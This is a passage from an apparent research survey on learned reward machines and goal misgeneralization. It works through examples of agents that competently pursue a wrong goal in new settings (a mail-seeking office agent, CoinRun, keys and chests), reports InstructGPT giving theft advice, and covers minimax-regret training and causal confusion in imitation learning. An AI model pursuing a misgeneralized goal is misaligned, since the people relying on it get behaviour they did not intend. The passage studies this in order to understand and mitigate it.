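The last row of the table shows that the benefit comes from having fewer candidates, however they are ruled out. Specifying that only o can give reward, and that o ends the episode, cuts the requirement by more than a third without removing any states. Any other set of 2.2 billion machines, whatever their size, would have the same guarantee as the three-state machines if the set were chosen before the learner saw the traces. Limiting the number of states is one convenient way to choose a small set in advance.

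The guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the traces. In the building where the mail lies beyond the coffee machine, "mail reached" makes no errors on "coffee, then mail, then office", so it satisfies the bound at every ε. In a new building with a separate door to the mail, it is wrong about every walk that goes from the mail to the office without coffee.

Rare exceptions in training do little to change this. If mo makes up one trace in a thousand, a sample of 490 has a probability of about 0.61 (0.999⁴⁹⁰) of missing it. The mail-only machine then remains a candidate with an error rate of 0.1%, far below the permitted 5%, even though mo could become the usual trace elsewhere.

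The formula's assumption of independent draws also fails when an agent explores, because its current machine influences which traces it collects next. It fails too when the traces are repeated recordings of the same demonstrator. In both cases, 490 traces can contain much less evidence than 490 independent ones would.

### Whether smaller consistent hypotheses predict better

The bound applies to every consistent machine in the set and does not establish whether the smallest is the most accurate. Researchers have studied that question in decision trees, which classify an example through a series of questions about its features. As with reward machines, many trees can fit the same data, and most tree learners aim for a small one.

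In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) generated all the decision trees that classified every training example correctly, leaving out trees with questions that did not divide the data. On many of their problems, the smallest trees were on average less accurate on new examples than slightly larger ones. In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, Geoffrey Webb (1996) added branches to finished trees without changing any prediction on the training data. The more complex trees were on average more accurate on new data.

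Decision trees have no memory, so these results may not carry over to reward machines. But the coffee example is small enough to check by counting. For "coffee, then office" and the traces o and cmo, there are 8 consistent two-state tables. There are 972 consistent three-state tables, if tables that differ only in state names or unreachable states count separately. The comparison below assumes the learner picks a consistent table at random, and it weights the test traces co, mo and cco equally.

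| | Two states | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of behaving exactly like the true machine | 1 in 8 | about 1 in 15 |
| Average accuracy on co, mo and cco | 33% | 39% |

Choosing the smaller size nearly doubles the chance of finding the true machine, which has two states. But it slightly lowers average accuracy on these three traces, because the wrong two-state machines make more mistakes on them.

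The first advantage disappears when the true task needs more memory than the coincidence. For the task "coffee, then mail, then office" and the traces o, co and cmo, no consistent two-state table predicts mo correctly, but 108 of the 486 consistent three-state tables do. A learner that picks one of the 486 at random therefore predicts mo correctly about 22% of the time, while a learner that always picks the fewest states never does.

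## How a wrong memory state produces confident wrong behaviour

A reward machine that tracks the mail instead of the coffee may cause no trouble until someone uses it in a building with a different layout.

### Seven moves in a new building

Suppose the true task is "coffee, then office", but the learner has settled on a two-state reward machine that tracks "mail reached". The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent reaches the mail. Reaching the office (o) earns 0 in u₀ and 1 in u₁. In the new building, the mail is three moves from the start and four from the office. The coffee machine is in another room, two moves from the start, three from the office and five from the mail. The agent gets reward only from the reward machine, and it practises in the new building until its Q-learning estimates settle.

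With a discount of 0.9 per move, a reward of 1 on move *n* is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ at the start.

| Route | Moves | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, office | 7 | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 | 0 |
| Coffee, office | 5 | 0 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 |
| Coffee, mail, office | 11 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 | 0.35 |

The agent goes to the mail, reaches the office on move seven and receives no reward. Its learning has worked correctly, because its initial estimate of 0.53 is exactly the value the machine assigns to this walk. The estimate rises to 0.73 at the mail and peaks at 1 on the square next to the office, just before the agent fails.

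The eleven-move route would satisfy both the learned reward machine and the true task. In the training building, the agent visited the coffee machine because it was on the way. Here, getting coffee would delay the predicted reward by four moves, so an agent that optimises well skips it.

### Table entries that no trace supports

The definition from Toro Icarte and colleagues requires a next state for every combination of machine state and label. OfficeWorld has eight kinds of event, so there are 256 possible labels and a two-state machine has 512 entries. A few traces use only a small number of these entries, and the learning method has to fill in the rest.

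Methods differ in how they fill in transitions that the traces don't cover. The automata of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues stay in the same state unless a learned rule applies, which treats an unfamiliar event as irrelevant. Xu and colleagues' merging method sends missing transitions to a sink state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces labels with formulas about the environment's state, such as "*x* is at least 2 and less than 3". Its solver's constraints apply only to transitions that the traces use. If some input still has no transition, the method adds one that stays in the same state and gives a reward of 0. The finished machine stores these guesses in the same form as transitions that many traces support.

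One of Krug and Neider's experiments shows how arbitrary the unsupported entries can be. The agent received rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting the left inner office, then the right one, and then returning to its starting position. The true machine then enters a final state that gives no more reward. Every episode ended there, so no trace showed what should happen next. With whole-number positions, the learned machine stayed in the state that gives 10, while with continuous positions it went back to an earlier state. Krug and Neider point out that both machines agree with the true one on every trace that can occur. But if the first were used where episodes continue, it would give another 10 whenever the agent returned to the start, because it doesn't distinguish having finished the task from being about to finish it.

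Whether a spurious state causes a failure can also depend on an arbitrary transition. The reward machines "mail reached" and "latest event was mail" both fit the training traces o and cmo, but if coffee follows mail, the first stays in u₁ and the second returns to u₀. Suppose that in a third building the coffee square lies on the shortest path from the mail to the office. An agent using the first machine walks over the coffee square and earns the true reward by luck. An agent using the second walks around it, because stepping on it would cancel the predicted reward, and so misses the true reward. Neither training trace contains coffee after mail, so the data do not favour either machine.

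Marking the unsupported entries would help in that case, but it would not reveal the error behind the seven-move failure. The trace mo uses the entries for m in u₀ and o in u₁. Both count as supported because the training trace cmo used them, but no training trace tested them without coffee first.

### How one experience spreads the error

Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) updates the estimates for every machine state after each move. It is the original form of the counterfactual method described earlier, with a separate set of estimates for each machine state. When action *a* leads from *s* to *s′* with label σ, QRM moves the estimate q(*s*, *u*, *a*) for every machine state *u* towards

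δᵣ(*u*, σ) + γ max q(*s′*, *u′*, *a′*),

where *u′* = δᵤ(*u*, σ), γ is the discount and the maximum is over the next action *a′*.

With the mail-only machine, even failed episodes raise the value of the wrong goal. Suppose the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate. The agent first walks straight from the start to the office, three moves away, without coffee or mail. It gets no reward, so QRM records 0 for the last move in u₀. But QRM also records 1 for the same move in u₁, because the machine gives a reward for reaching the office from that state. On a second identical walk, the middle move gets a value of 0.9 in u₁, and on a third, the first move gets 0.81. After three failures, the agent's estimate for this walk is 0.81 once it has the mail, although it has never visited the mail in this building. When it does step onto the mail, the maximum in the formula begins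 to carry such values into u₀.

Like ordinary Q-learning, the counterfactual method converges to an optimal policy for whatever reward machine it is given. The proof by Toro Icarte and colleagues requires only that the synthetic experiences follow the environment's real transition probabilities, and they do even if the machine's rewards are wrong.

In some systems, the machine also supplies the reward for the state the agent is actually in. The version of QRM used by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues pays 1 when the automaton enters its accepting state and ignores the environment's own reward. Parac and colleagues do something similar in Prob-IRM. On each move, the agent receives

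(change in the probability of the accepting state) − (change in the probability of the rejecting state).

If the mail-only machine's probability of acceptance rises from 0 to 0.98 at the office, the agent receives a reward of 0.98 for a walk that achieved nothing.

### Bonuses for progress along the wrong path

Reward shaping can steer the agent towards the mail before it reaches the office. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues add a bonus F(*u*, *u′*) = γΦ(*u′*) − Φ(*u*) whenever the machine goes from *u* to *u′*. The potential Φ(*u*) is the number of machine states minus the number of edges from *u* to the accepting state. If no path leads there, the potential is minus infinity, which they replace with about minus a million.

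In this form, the mail-only machine has four states, including accepting and rejecting states. The potentials are 2 for u₀, 3 for u₁ and 4 for the accepting state. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses are as follows.

| Move | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Any move before the mail, including onto the coffee machine | −0.2 |
| Onto the mail | +0.7 |
| Any move between the mail and the office | −0.3 |
| Into the office after the mail | +0.6 |
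| Into the office without the mail | about −900,000 |

The agent first receives a positive signal on its third move, at the mail. Fetching coffee counts as another wasted move, and taking the coffee straight to the office brings a very large penalty.

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies for whichever reward it supplements, so the mail route stays optimal when these bonuses are added to the machine's own reward. If the potential counts as zero when the episode ends, adding the bonuses to the true reward leaves the coffee route optimal, because the discounted bonuses total −2 on every route to the office. That guarantee fails with the final bonuses in the table. The coffee route loses about 590,000 after discounting and the mail route only about 0.09, so the mail route has the higher return even though the agent also receives the true reward.

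A milder version of the problem occurred with correct machines. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' coffee automaton has a direct edge to success for maps where the coffee machine and the office share a square. Fetching coffee therefore doesn't reduce the shortest-path distance to success, and it earns the agent a bonus of −0.03 with γ = 0.99, even though the agent has to fetch the coffee first on most maps. Agents learned faster when the researchers based the bonus on the longest path instead, which gives +0.97 for the coffee.

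### Endings that rule out recovery

Accepting and rejecting states are absorbing, so the machine never leaves them. In the original OfficeWorld task, an early visit to the office does not end the episode, so the agent that arrives without coffee on move seven could still walk three moves to the coffee machine and three back. It would then earn the true reward on move 13, worth 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 when discounted to the start of the episode.

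The mail-only machine has already accepted by then and gives no reward for the extra six moves. Prob-IRM would also end the episode, because the probability of the accepting state would have passed its 0.5 cut-off. The agent would then never experience the recovery that would show what was missing on the first visit.

Like other predictions of too little reward, a wrong rejecting state goes undetected because a trained agent avoids the routes that would reveal the error.

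### Belief about the state and doubt about the machine

Prob-IRM represents uncertainty about which state its machine is in, but not about whether it has the right machine. Let *h* be the sensor readings so far, *D* the training traces and *M* a candidate machine. A prediction that included both kinds of uncertainty would be

expected reward for o = Σ P(*M* | *D*) Σ P(*u* | *h*, *M*) δᵣ(*u*, o),

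where the first sum runs over candidate machines and the second over the states of each one, using that machine's own rewards. Prob-IRM's belief update supplies the second sum for a single machine, which in effect gives that machine a probability of 1.

With accurate sensors, the agent on the seven-move walk assigns probability 1 to u₁ from the mail onwards. That belief is correct, because the machine is in u₁. But the machine gives the wrong reward there, and better sensors would not expose that error.

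Eight two-state tables fit o and cmo. Six of them predict a reward for mo, four for co and all eight for cmo. The agent might act differently if it were unsure which table is correct. If it gave the eight tables equal weight, its expected returns in the new building would be as follows.

| Route | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, office | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Coffee, office | 0.33 | 0.48 |
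| Coffee, mail, office | 0.35 | 0.90 |

At a discount of 0.9, the agent would still choose the mail route, though by a small margin. At 0.99, delay reduces the value of a reward only slightly, so the agent would take the eleven-move route and receive the true reward. An agent that uses only the mail-only machine chooses the mail route at both discounts. Doubt about the machine therefore doesn't guarantee the right action, but it makes the agent take the disagreement over mo into account.

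Parac and colleagues describe a case in which the agent can reach the office only after visiting the coffee machine. A learner that prefers small reward machines leaves out the coffee and keeps a single transition, from the initial state to success at the office. With only one working state, the agent is certain of its state before it reaches the office. The reward machine also predicts every outcome in that building correctly, so Prob-IRM's measure of surprise does not trigger relearning. Parac and colleagues note that sensor noise might help, because a missed coffee reading breaks the perfect correlation between observing coffee and reaching the office.

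### What true rewards can correct

If the machine serves only as memory, the agent soon learns from the environment's reward that the mail route earns nothing, but it still can't tell whether it has the coffee. Suppose the coffee room has one doorway, next to the start and two moves from the office, with the coffee just inside. At the doorway, the agent should go in if it has no coffee and head for the office if it does, but its position and machine state are the same in both cases. If it always goes in, it never gets to the office, and if it never goes in, it arrives without coffee. It does best by choosing at random, going in about 70% of the time. Its average return is then about 0.32, compared with 0.66 for an agent that remembers whether it has the coffee.

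A faulty machine can also restrict the agent's choices. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested a hierarchical method in which the agent learns a separate skill for satisfying each edge's condition and uses the environment's true reward to choose among the skills available in its current state. The mail-only machine has just two edges from u₀, one leading toward success when the agent reaches the mail and one leading to failure when it reaches the office without the mail. Because the agent has no skill for fetching coffee, true rewards can lower its estimates for both choices without giving it a better one.

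If the machine supplies the reward during training, the agent pursues the mail, but a check against real outcomes can stop this behaviour. Krug and Neider compare the machine's rewards with the environment's and learn a new machine after a mismatch. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues do much the same after a misclassified trace. The first seven-move failure would remove the wrong machine, because the trace mo with reward 0 contradicts it.

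This correction depends on a signal from outside the machine, such as a person's judgement of whether the agent has completed the task, as Parac and colleagues suggest. If the machine alone specifies the task in the new building, there is no such signal. The machine both predicts and supplies the reward of 1 for the seventh move, so the agent can repeat the walk indefinitely without producing a counterexample.

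## When the learned automaton's error counts as goal misgeneralization

The agent that repeats the seven-move walk to the mail and then the office is competent but pursues the wrong goal. Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on whether one takes the training reward to be the true rewards in the recorded traces or the rewards that the learned machine later gave the agent.

### Two definitions

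*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) considers an agent that trains on a reward *R* and then moves to an environment unlike its training environments. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of *R* there because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward *R′*. The paper calls *R* the intended objective and *R′* the behavioural objective.

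To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of the policy's path τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over agents that pursue various rewards, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over "devices", which are fixed rules for choosing an action from an observation. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a 20 by 20 grid, this method assigned a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced paths leading straight to the goal's old position, and 0.067 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The wandering paths are an example of capability failure, in which the policy no longer does anything sensible.

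Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that applies to any learning system. A model is capable of a task if someone could quickly tune it to perform the task well, compared with training a model from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the new setting:

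- The model is capable of the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The model does not need to represent a goal internally. The capability condition is an addition to Langosco and colleagues' definition, and it excludes models that could not have pursued the intended goal anyway.

Both papers also require the training reward to be correct. If the designers trained the agent on a wrong reward, the problem is reward misspecification. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward while behaving in an unintended way, whereas an agent that misgeneralises its goal scores poorly on the reward it trained on.

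### Applying the definitions to learned machines

Langosco and colleagues' definition assumes that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The coffee task meets this condition if the environment's state is adjusted to include the current states of both the true machine and the learned one. Shah and colleagues' definition needs no such adjustment because it allows a model's input to be a whole history.

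The seven-move walk earns no true reward, and it is the best possible route for "mail, then office". The agent also seems capable of the intended task. If someone edited the learned machine so that coffee, not mail, moved it from u₀ to u₁, the agent would mainly have to learn the way to the coffee. QRM has already taught it how to reach the office from the squares it has explored when the machine is in u₁. But if the labelling function never reported coffee, no edit to the transitions could express the task, so the agent would lack a capability, at least until someone added the missing event.

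Other learned machines for the coffee task give different verdicts, assuming that all the training traces were accurate.

| Learned machine | New building | Behaviour | Goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reached | Coffee and mail in separate rooms | Goes to the mail, then the office | Yes |
| Every arrival at the office pays | Direct route to the office | Goes straight to the office | Yes |
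| Odd number of coffees | One coffee machine, passed once | Delivers coffee correctly | No, because nothing fails |
| Mail reached, but a second mail leads to a sink that pays nothing | Two mail slots on every route to the office | Has no reward to aim for and acts arbitrarily | No, because it pursues no other goal |

A spurious memory state is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for goal misgeneralization. The machine that rewards every arrival has only one state, and it fails because it doesn't make a needed distinction. The odd-coffee machine has a spurious state, but that state would cause trouble only in certain buildings, such as one with two coffee machines in a row on the way to the office.

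Errors in the records make the classification less clear. Shah and colleagues discuss a similar doubt about InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store despite being trained to be harmless. They argue that this is not goal misgeneralization if the people who rated its answers in training would have preferred that advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were noisy, and Shah and colleagues do not settle the case. When a sensor fails to detect the coffee, the recorded reward is right but the events attached to it are wrong. A learner that then rewards the mail is following false evidence. This fits the definition less well than choosing the wrong goal when accurate evidence is consistent with several.

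### Judging the whole system or the policy learner

Even with accurate traces, we can classify the seven-move walk in two ways. On the whole-system reading, the machine learner and the policy learner are one system. That system received correct rewards, inferred a machine that fits them, and competently pursued the wrong goal in a new building, so on this reading the walk is goal misgeneralization.

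An example from Shah and colleagues supports the whole-system reading. An assistant uses two of Alice's past choices to learn how to book flights for her. It searches for weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain her choices, and books whichever flight scores highest. Alice strongly prefers non-stop flights and dislikes high prices and night flights. In each training list, however, the only non-stop flight left at night and cost more than one of the alternatives. Her true weights for cost, stops and night travel are (−1, −5, −3), but the weights (1, −5, 2) explain both choices equally well. An assistant with those weights books expensive night flights, and in the test it picks the flight that is worst for Alice.

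Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization, although the assistant correctly maximises the reward it inferred. The inferred weights correspond to the learned reward machine, and choosing the highest-scoring flight corresponds to following the machine's optimal policy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes a similar view of an agent that plans with a biased reward model. Better predictions of its environment could worsen such an agent's goal misgeneralization, because it would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

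The component reading considers the policy learner separately. In the new building, this learner receives a reward of 1 for taking the mail to the office and finds the route with the highest return under that reward. By the test of Langosco and colleagues, this is misspecification, because the agent scores as highly as possible on the reward it trains on. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also focuses on the policy's own rewards, using the term policy misgeneralization for policies that perform poorly in deployment even if their training rewards were perfectly correct.

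The older terms inner and outer alignment do not settle the question. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines outer alignment as closing the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intentions. If the learned reward machine counts as the training objective, its error is an outer alignment error. The paper also describes inner alignment as a problem entirely inside the machine learning system, which is where the reward machine's error arises. But the inner alignment problem it describes concerns learned models that carry out their own optimisation, and a reward machine only computes rewards.

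The two readings differ only if the policy learner receives false rewards. In the one-way corridor, the SRMI algorithm from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* could settle on "mail reached", and every reward for a step the agent actually took would be correct. Suppose the agent's policy can handle new layouts and someone moves the agent to another building without further training. If it then heads for the mail and ignores the coffee, both readings classify the failure as goal misgeneralization, provided that the policy was not shaped by false rewards in the counterfactual updates of QRM, which SRMI uses. In the seven-move example, by contrast, the agent practised in the new building on the machine's false rewards.

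The whole-system reading fits better when the question is whether correct training data was enough to give the system the intended goal. The component reading is more useful for deciding what to repair, because more policy training will not help while the machine gives the wrong reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both kinds of error can occur in one system. Even with a correct reward machine, an agent's neural-network policy could still learn to go to the corner where the coffee always stood in training.

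### The experiments closest to a memory error

The main demonstrations of goal misgeneralization use neural networks without reward machines. Several of them involve tasks in which earlier events matter.

In the keys-and-chests task of Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a maze collects keys and uses one to open each chest. It is rewarded only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent routinely detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although only half of them could be useful and the detour delayed its reward. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display.

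A reward machine could make a similar mistake by rewarding each key. Faulty memory was not the cause in this experiment, because the network had no memory of its own and the display showed how many keys the agent held. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because they were more frequent than chest openings and still predicted the reward in training.

CoinRun, a platform game, needs even less memory. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in test levels, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this behaviour. Shah and colleagues replicated the result with ten training runs per setting. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the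 last 20% of the level then found coins anywhere in the level.

The CoinRun experiments also showed that one agent can contain two different wrong goals. The agent's value network, which estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, with or without a coin. Its policy network, which chose its actions, had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

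The cultural transmission task is the most similar to the tasks reward machines usually represent, because the agent has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. The order changes each episode, and the agent does not know it at the start. It gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order was sometimes present and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot left.

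Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. In tests with five spheres, the agent kept following the partner and did far worse than a random policy. The agent could observe its penalties, so it had the information needed to detect the problem. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure.

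While the partner is present, following it takes less memory than completing the intended task, which requires the agent to keep track of the order and its own progress. This resembles the building where "mail reached" needs two states and "coffee, then mail" needs three. The comparison is loose, since the agent did use memory after the partner left.

Another example from Shah and colleagues involves an unnecessary step like the one the coffee-then-mail machine requires. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When Gopher had to evaluate an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering. They describe Gopher's goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. A reward machine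 that encoded this goal would have a spurious state for "question asked". Gopher learned the pattern from its prompt, without any reinforcement learning on the task.

Longer episodes caused the failure in the Monster Gridworld, where agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training, and in 200-step episodes they kept collecting too many shields after destroying the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. Krug and Neider's learned machine is vulnerable to the same change, because it would keep giving a reward of 10 if episodes continued past their usual end.

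### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask how rare situations that distinguish a true goal *R* from a proxy goal *R̃* can be before training fails. They call each possible environment layout a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C*-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best possible return under the true goal.

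This test is weaker than looking for a distinguishing trace. An ordinary building can permit the trace cco, on which the odd-coffee machine is wrong, and still be a non-distinguishing level because no optimal policy fetches a second coffee.

Let α be the share of *C*-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with β larger than α. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Standard training aims for the highest average return over the training levels. The first theorem shows that if training stops within ε of the best average and α ≤ ε, the resulting policy may be optimal for the proxy in deployment yet fall short on the true goal by more than β*C*. This can happen because a policy that follows the proxy loses no return on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return in training is at most α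 below the best.

With the discount of 0.9 used earlier, the mail-seeking agent loses 0.66 in the building where the coffee and mail are in separate rooms. If 1% of training buildings are like this and the rest are non-distinguishing, its average loss in training is about 0.007. If every building in deployment is like this, its average loss rises to 0.66.

The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

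G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return under the true goal and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them. The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment. The agent can see the level, so some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret everywhere. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, however common the level becomes later.

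Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the true goal is the cheese and the proxy is the top left corner, where the cheese usually lies.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy is the dish that usually holds the cheese.
- In Keys and Chests, most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests.

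The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Domain randomization, the standard method, draws levels from this fixed mixture. The researchers compared it with two regret-based methods. PLR⊥ keeps a store of high-regret levels and replays them, while ACCEL also makes random edits to its stored levels. Both methods estimated regret from either the highest return the agent had achieved on the level or the exact best possible return, which a separate algorithm computed.

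| Maze | Distinguishing share at which domain randomization succeeds | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All succeed at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Succeed at some shares where domain randomization fails |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeds with exact regret but does worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

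ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested. The regret estimates failed in Keys and Chests because an agent rarely earns a high return by chance when there are few chests. The highest recorded return was therefore too low, and the adversary underestimated how much return the agent was missing. At a share of 0%, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization only if its edits could create distinguishing levels.

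The theorem assumes that the agent receives the true reward in distinguishing levels, but a wrong reward machine breaks this assumption. In the separate-rooms building, the mail-only machine predicts a return of 0.53 for its best route, and the mail-seeking agent collects that amount. The agent's regret under the machine is therefore 0, although its true regret is 0.66. An adversary that relied on the machine would have no reason to choose that building. It would instead choose buildings where the agent has trouble reaching the mail, which would train the agent to pursue the wrong goal more reliably.

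### Goals that persist from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined how the order of training affects an agent's goals. Their agents moved through 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents each trained on one object. Copies of them then trained on a second object, making 96 more agents and 108 in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

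The researchers then had every agent choose between the objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never been training goals. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first. To test whether an agent's choices were coherent, they fitted a single score for each object to three-quarters of the pairs and used the scores to predict the rest. For 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences across pairs of objects.

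Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. After training on a second goal, agents still valued features of the first, even those the second did not share. If the two goals did share a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new features.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training adjusts the feature values only until the current goal's value reaches a target. A simplified version reproduces all three effects. Suppose every feature value starts at 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and the target is 1.

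| Feature | Red cross only | Red diamond only | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the second stage begins, a red diamond is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training only has to add 0.25 to each of its features. Given a blue cross and a blue diamond, this agent would prefer the cross, even though its most recent goal was a diamond.

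The full model has 57 fitted parameters and predicted the choices of 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation. Each agent had only one random seed, and all used the same kind of network and training algorithm.

Reward-machine learners can also carry early errors forward, but through their training examples. These include traces that an earlier machine led the agent to collect and, in Parac and colleagues' Prob-IRM method, examples generated from the machine itself.

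### What carries over to reward machines

For both networks and reward machines, two goals can agree on all the training evidence and disagree elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general version of this argument. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but very different ones in some new situation, a training process that could produce any capable agent that is optimal in training might produce one that pursues the wrong goal. Shehab and colleagues' policy-equivalent machines have the same optimal policies in training by definition, and those policies can be very different in a new building.

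The amount of contrary evidence needed in the maze experiments does not transfer as directly to automaton learning. In those experiments, domain randomization still failed when a small share of levels distinguished the goals. A learner that requires exact consistency must reject the mail-only machine after a single accurate trace of mo with reward 0. If 0.1% of traces are of this kind, about 3,000 independently sampled traces have a 95% chance of including at least one. Prob-IRM, which can ignore a rare trace, lies between these cases.

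The preference for shape over colour is also specific to the networks that Brown and Young studied. When several reward machines fit the traces, the learner's choice among them depends on how it measures size, how it breaks ties and which events the labelling function outputs. None of these has an obvious equivalent in a network trained by gradient descent.

A reward machine's goal is written down. Langosco and colleagues had to infer what goal their CoinRun agent had learned by moving coins and opening walls, whereas the mail-only machine's table shows directly that it gives reward for mail. A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a similar example with a policy written as a decision tree. The goal was always in the top right corner during training, and the tree showed that the agent had not learned to seek the goal in general. Reading a machine helps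 only if the reader knows the intended task, because the table does not show whether the designer intended the reward for mail or it arose by coincidence.

No published experiment appears to have measured goal misgeneralization in an agent with a learned reward machine. Papers on learning these machines usually report other quantities, such as the agent's reward in its training environment. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), for example, measures inference time and the number of states. Hyde and Santos came close with machines that accepted coffee and mail in only one order, but they did not report moving the agents that used them to a building that favoured the other order.

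The link between spurious memory states and goal misgeneralization is therefore inferred from their shared structure, with support from worked examples and experiments on other kinds of agent. A direct test would involve learning a machine in buildings where coffee and mail are together, then having an agent use it in buildings where they are apart. To meet the definition of Shah and colleagues, the test would also have to show that the same agent can quickly learn to deliver coffee once given the correct machine.

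## Comparison with causal confusion in imitation learning

The direct test is still missing for reward machines, but researchers have studied a similar error in imitation learning for years. An imitator learns from an expert's recorded actions and needs no reward. In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the expert's observations, and its predictions then control a car or robot. Causal confusion occurs when an imitator relies on a variable that predicts the expert's action but does not cause it.

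### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same images without the dashboard. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light stays off until the car brakes.

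In the causal graph from "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning", the observation at time *t* consists of variables X₁, …, Xₙ. Some of them cause the expert's action A, and the rest are nuisance variables. The previous observation and action influence all the variables, so a nuisance variable can correlate with A without affecting it. For example, a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the brake indicator light predicts braking well. Once the imitator takes control, its own actions determine the light and the correlation breaks down.

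A robust imitator has to model *p*(A | do(X)), which describes how the expert would act if someone set the observation X by hand. Switching on the light by hand would not make the expert brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, modelling these responses correctly requires the correct causal graph.

Extra information can therefore make an imitator worse by giving it another shortcut. To test this, the researchers added the expert's previous action to the observations in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a number on the screen. Networks with and without this addition had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, and all of them predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But the networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or failed completely. In Pong,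 the network given the extra number played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

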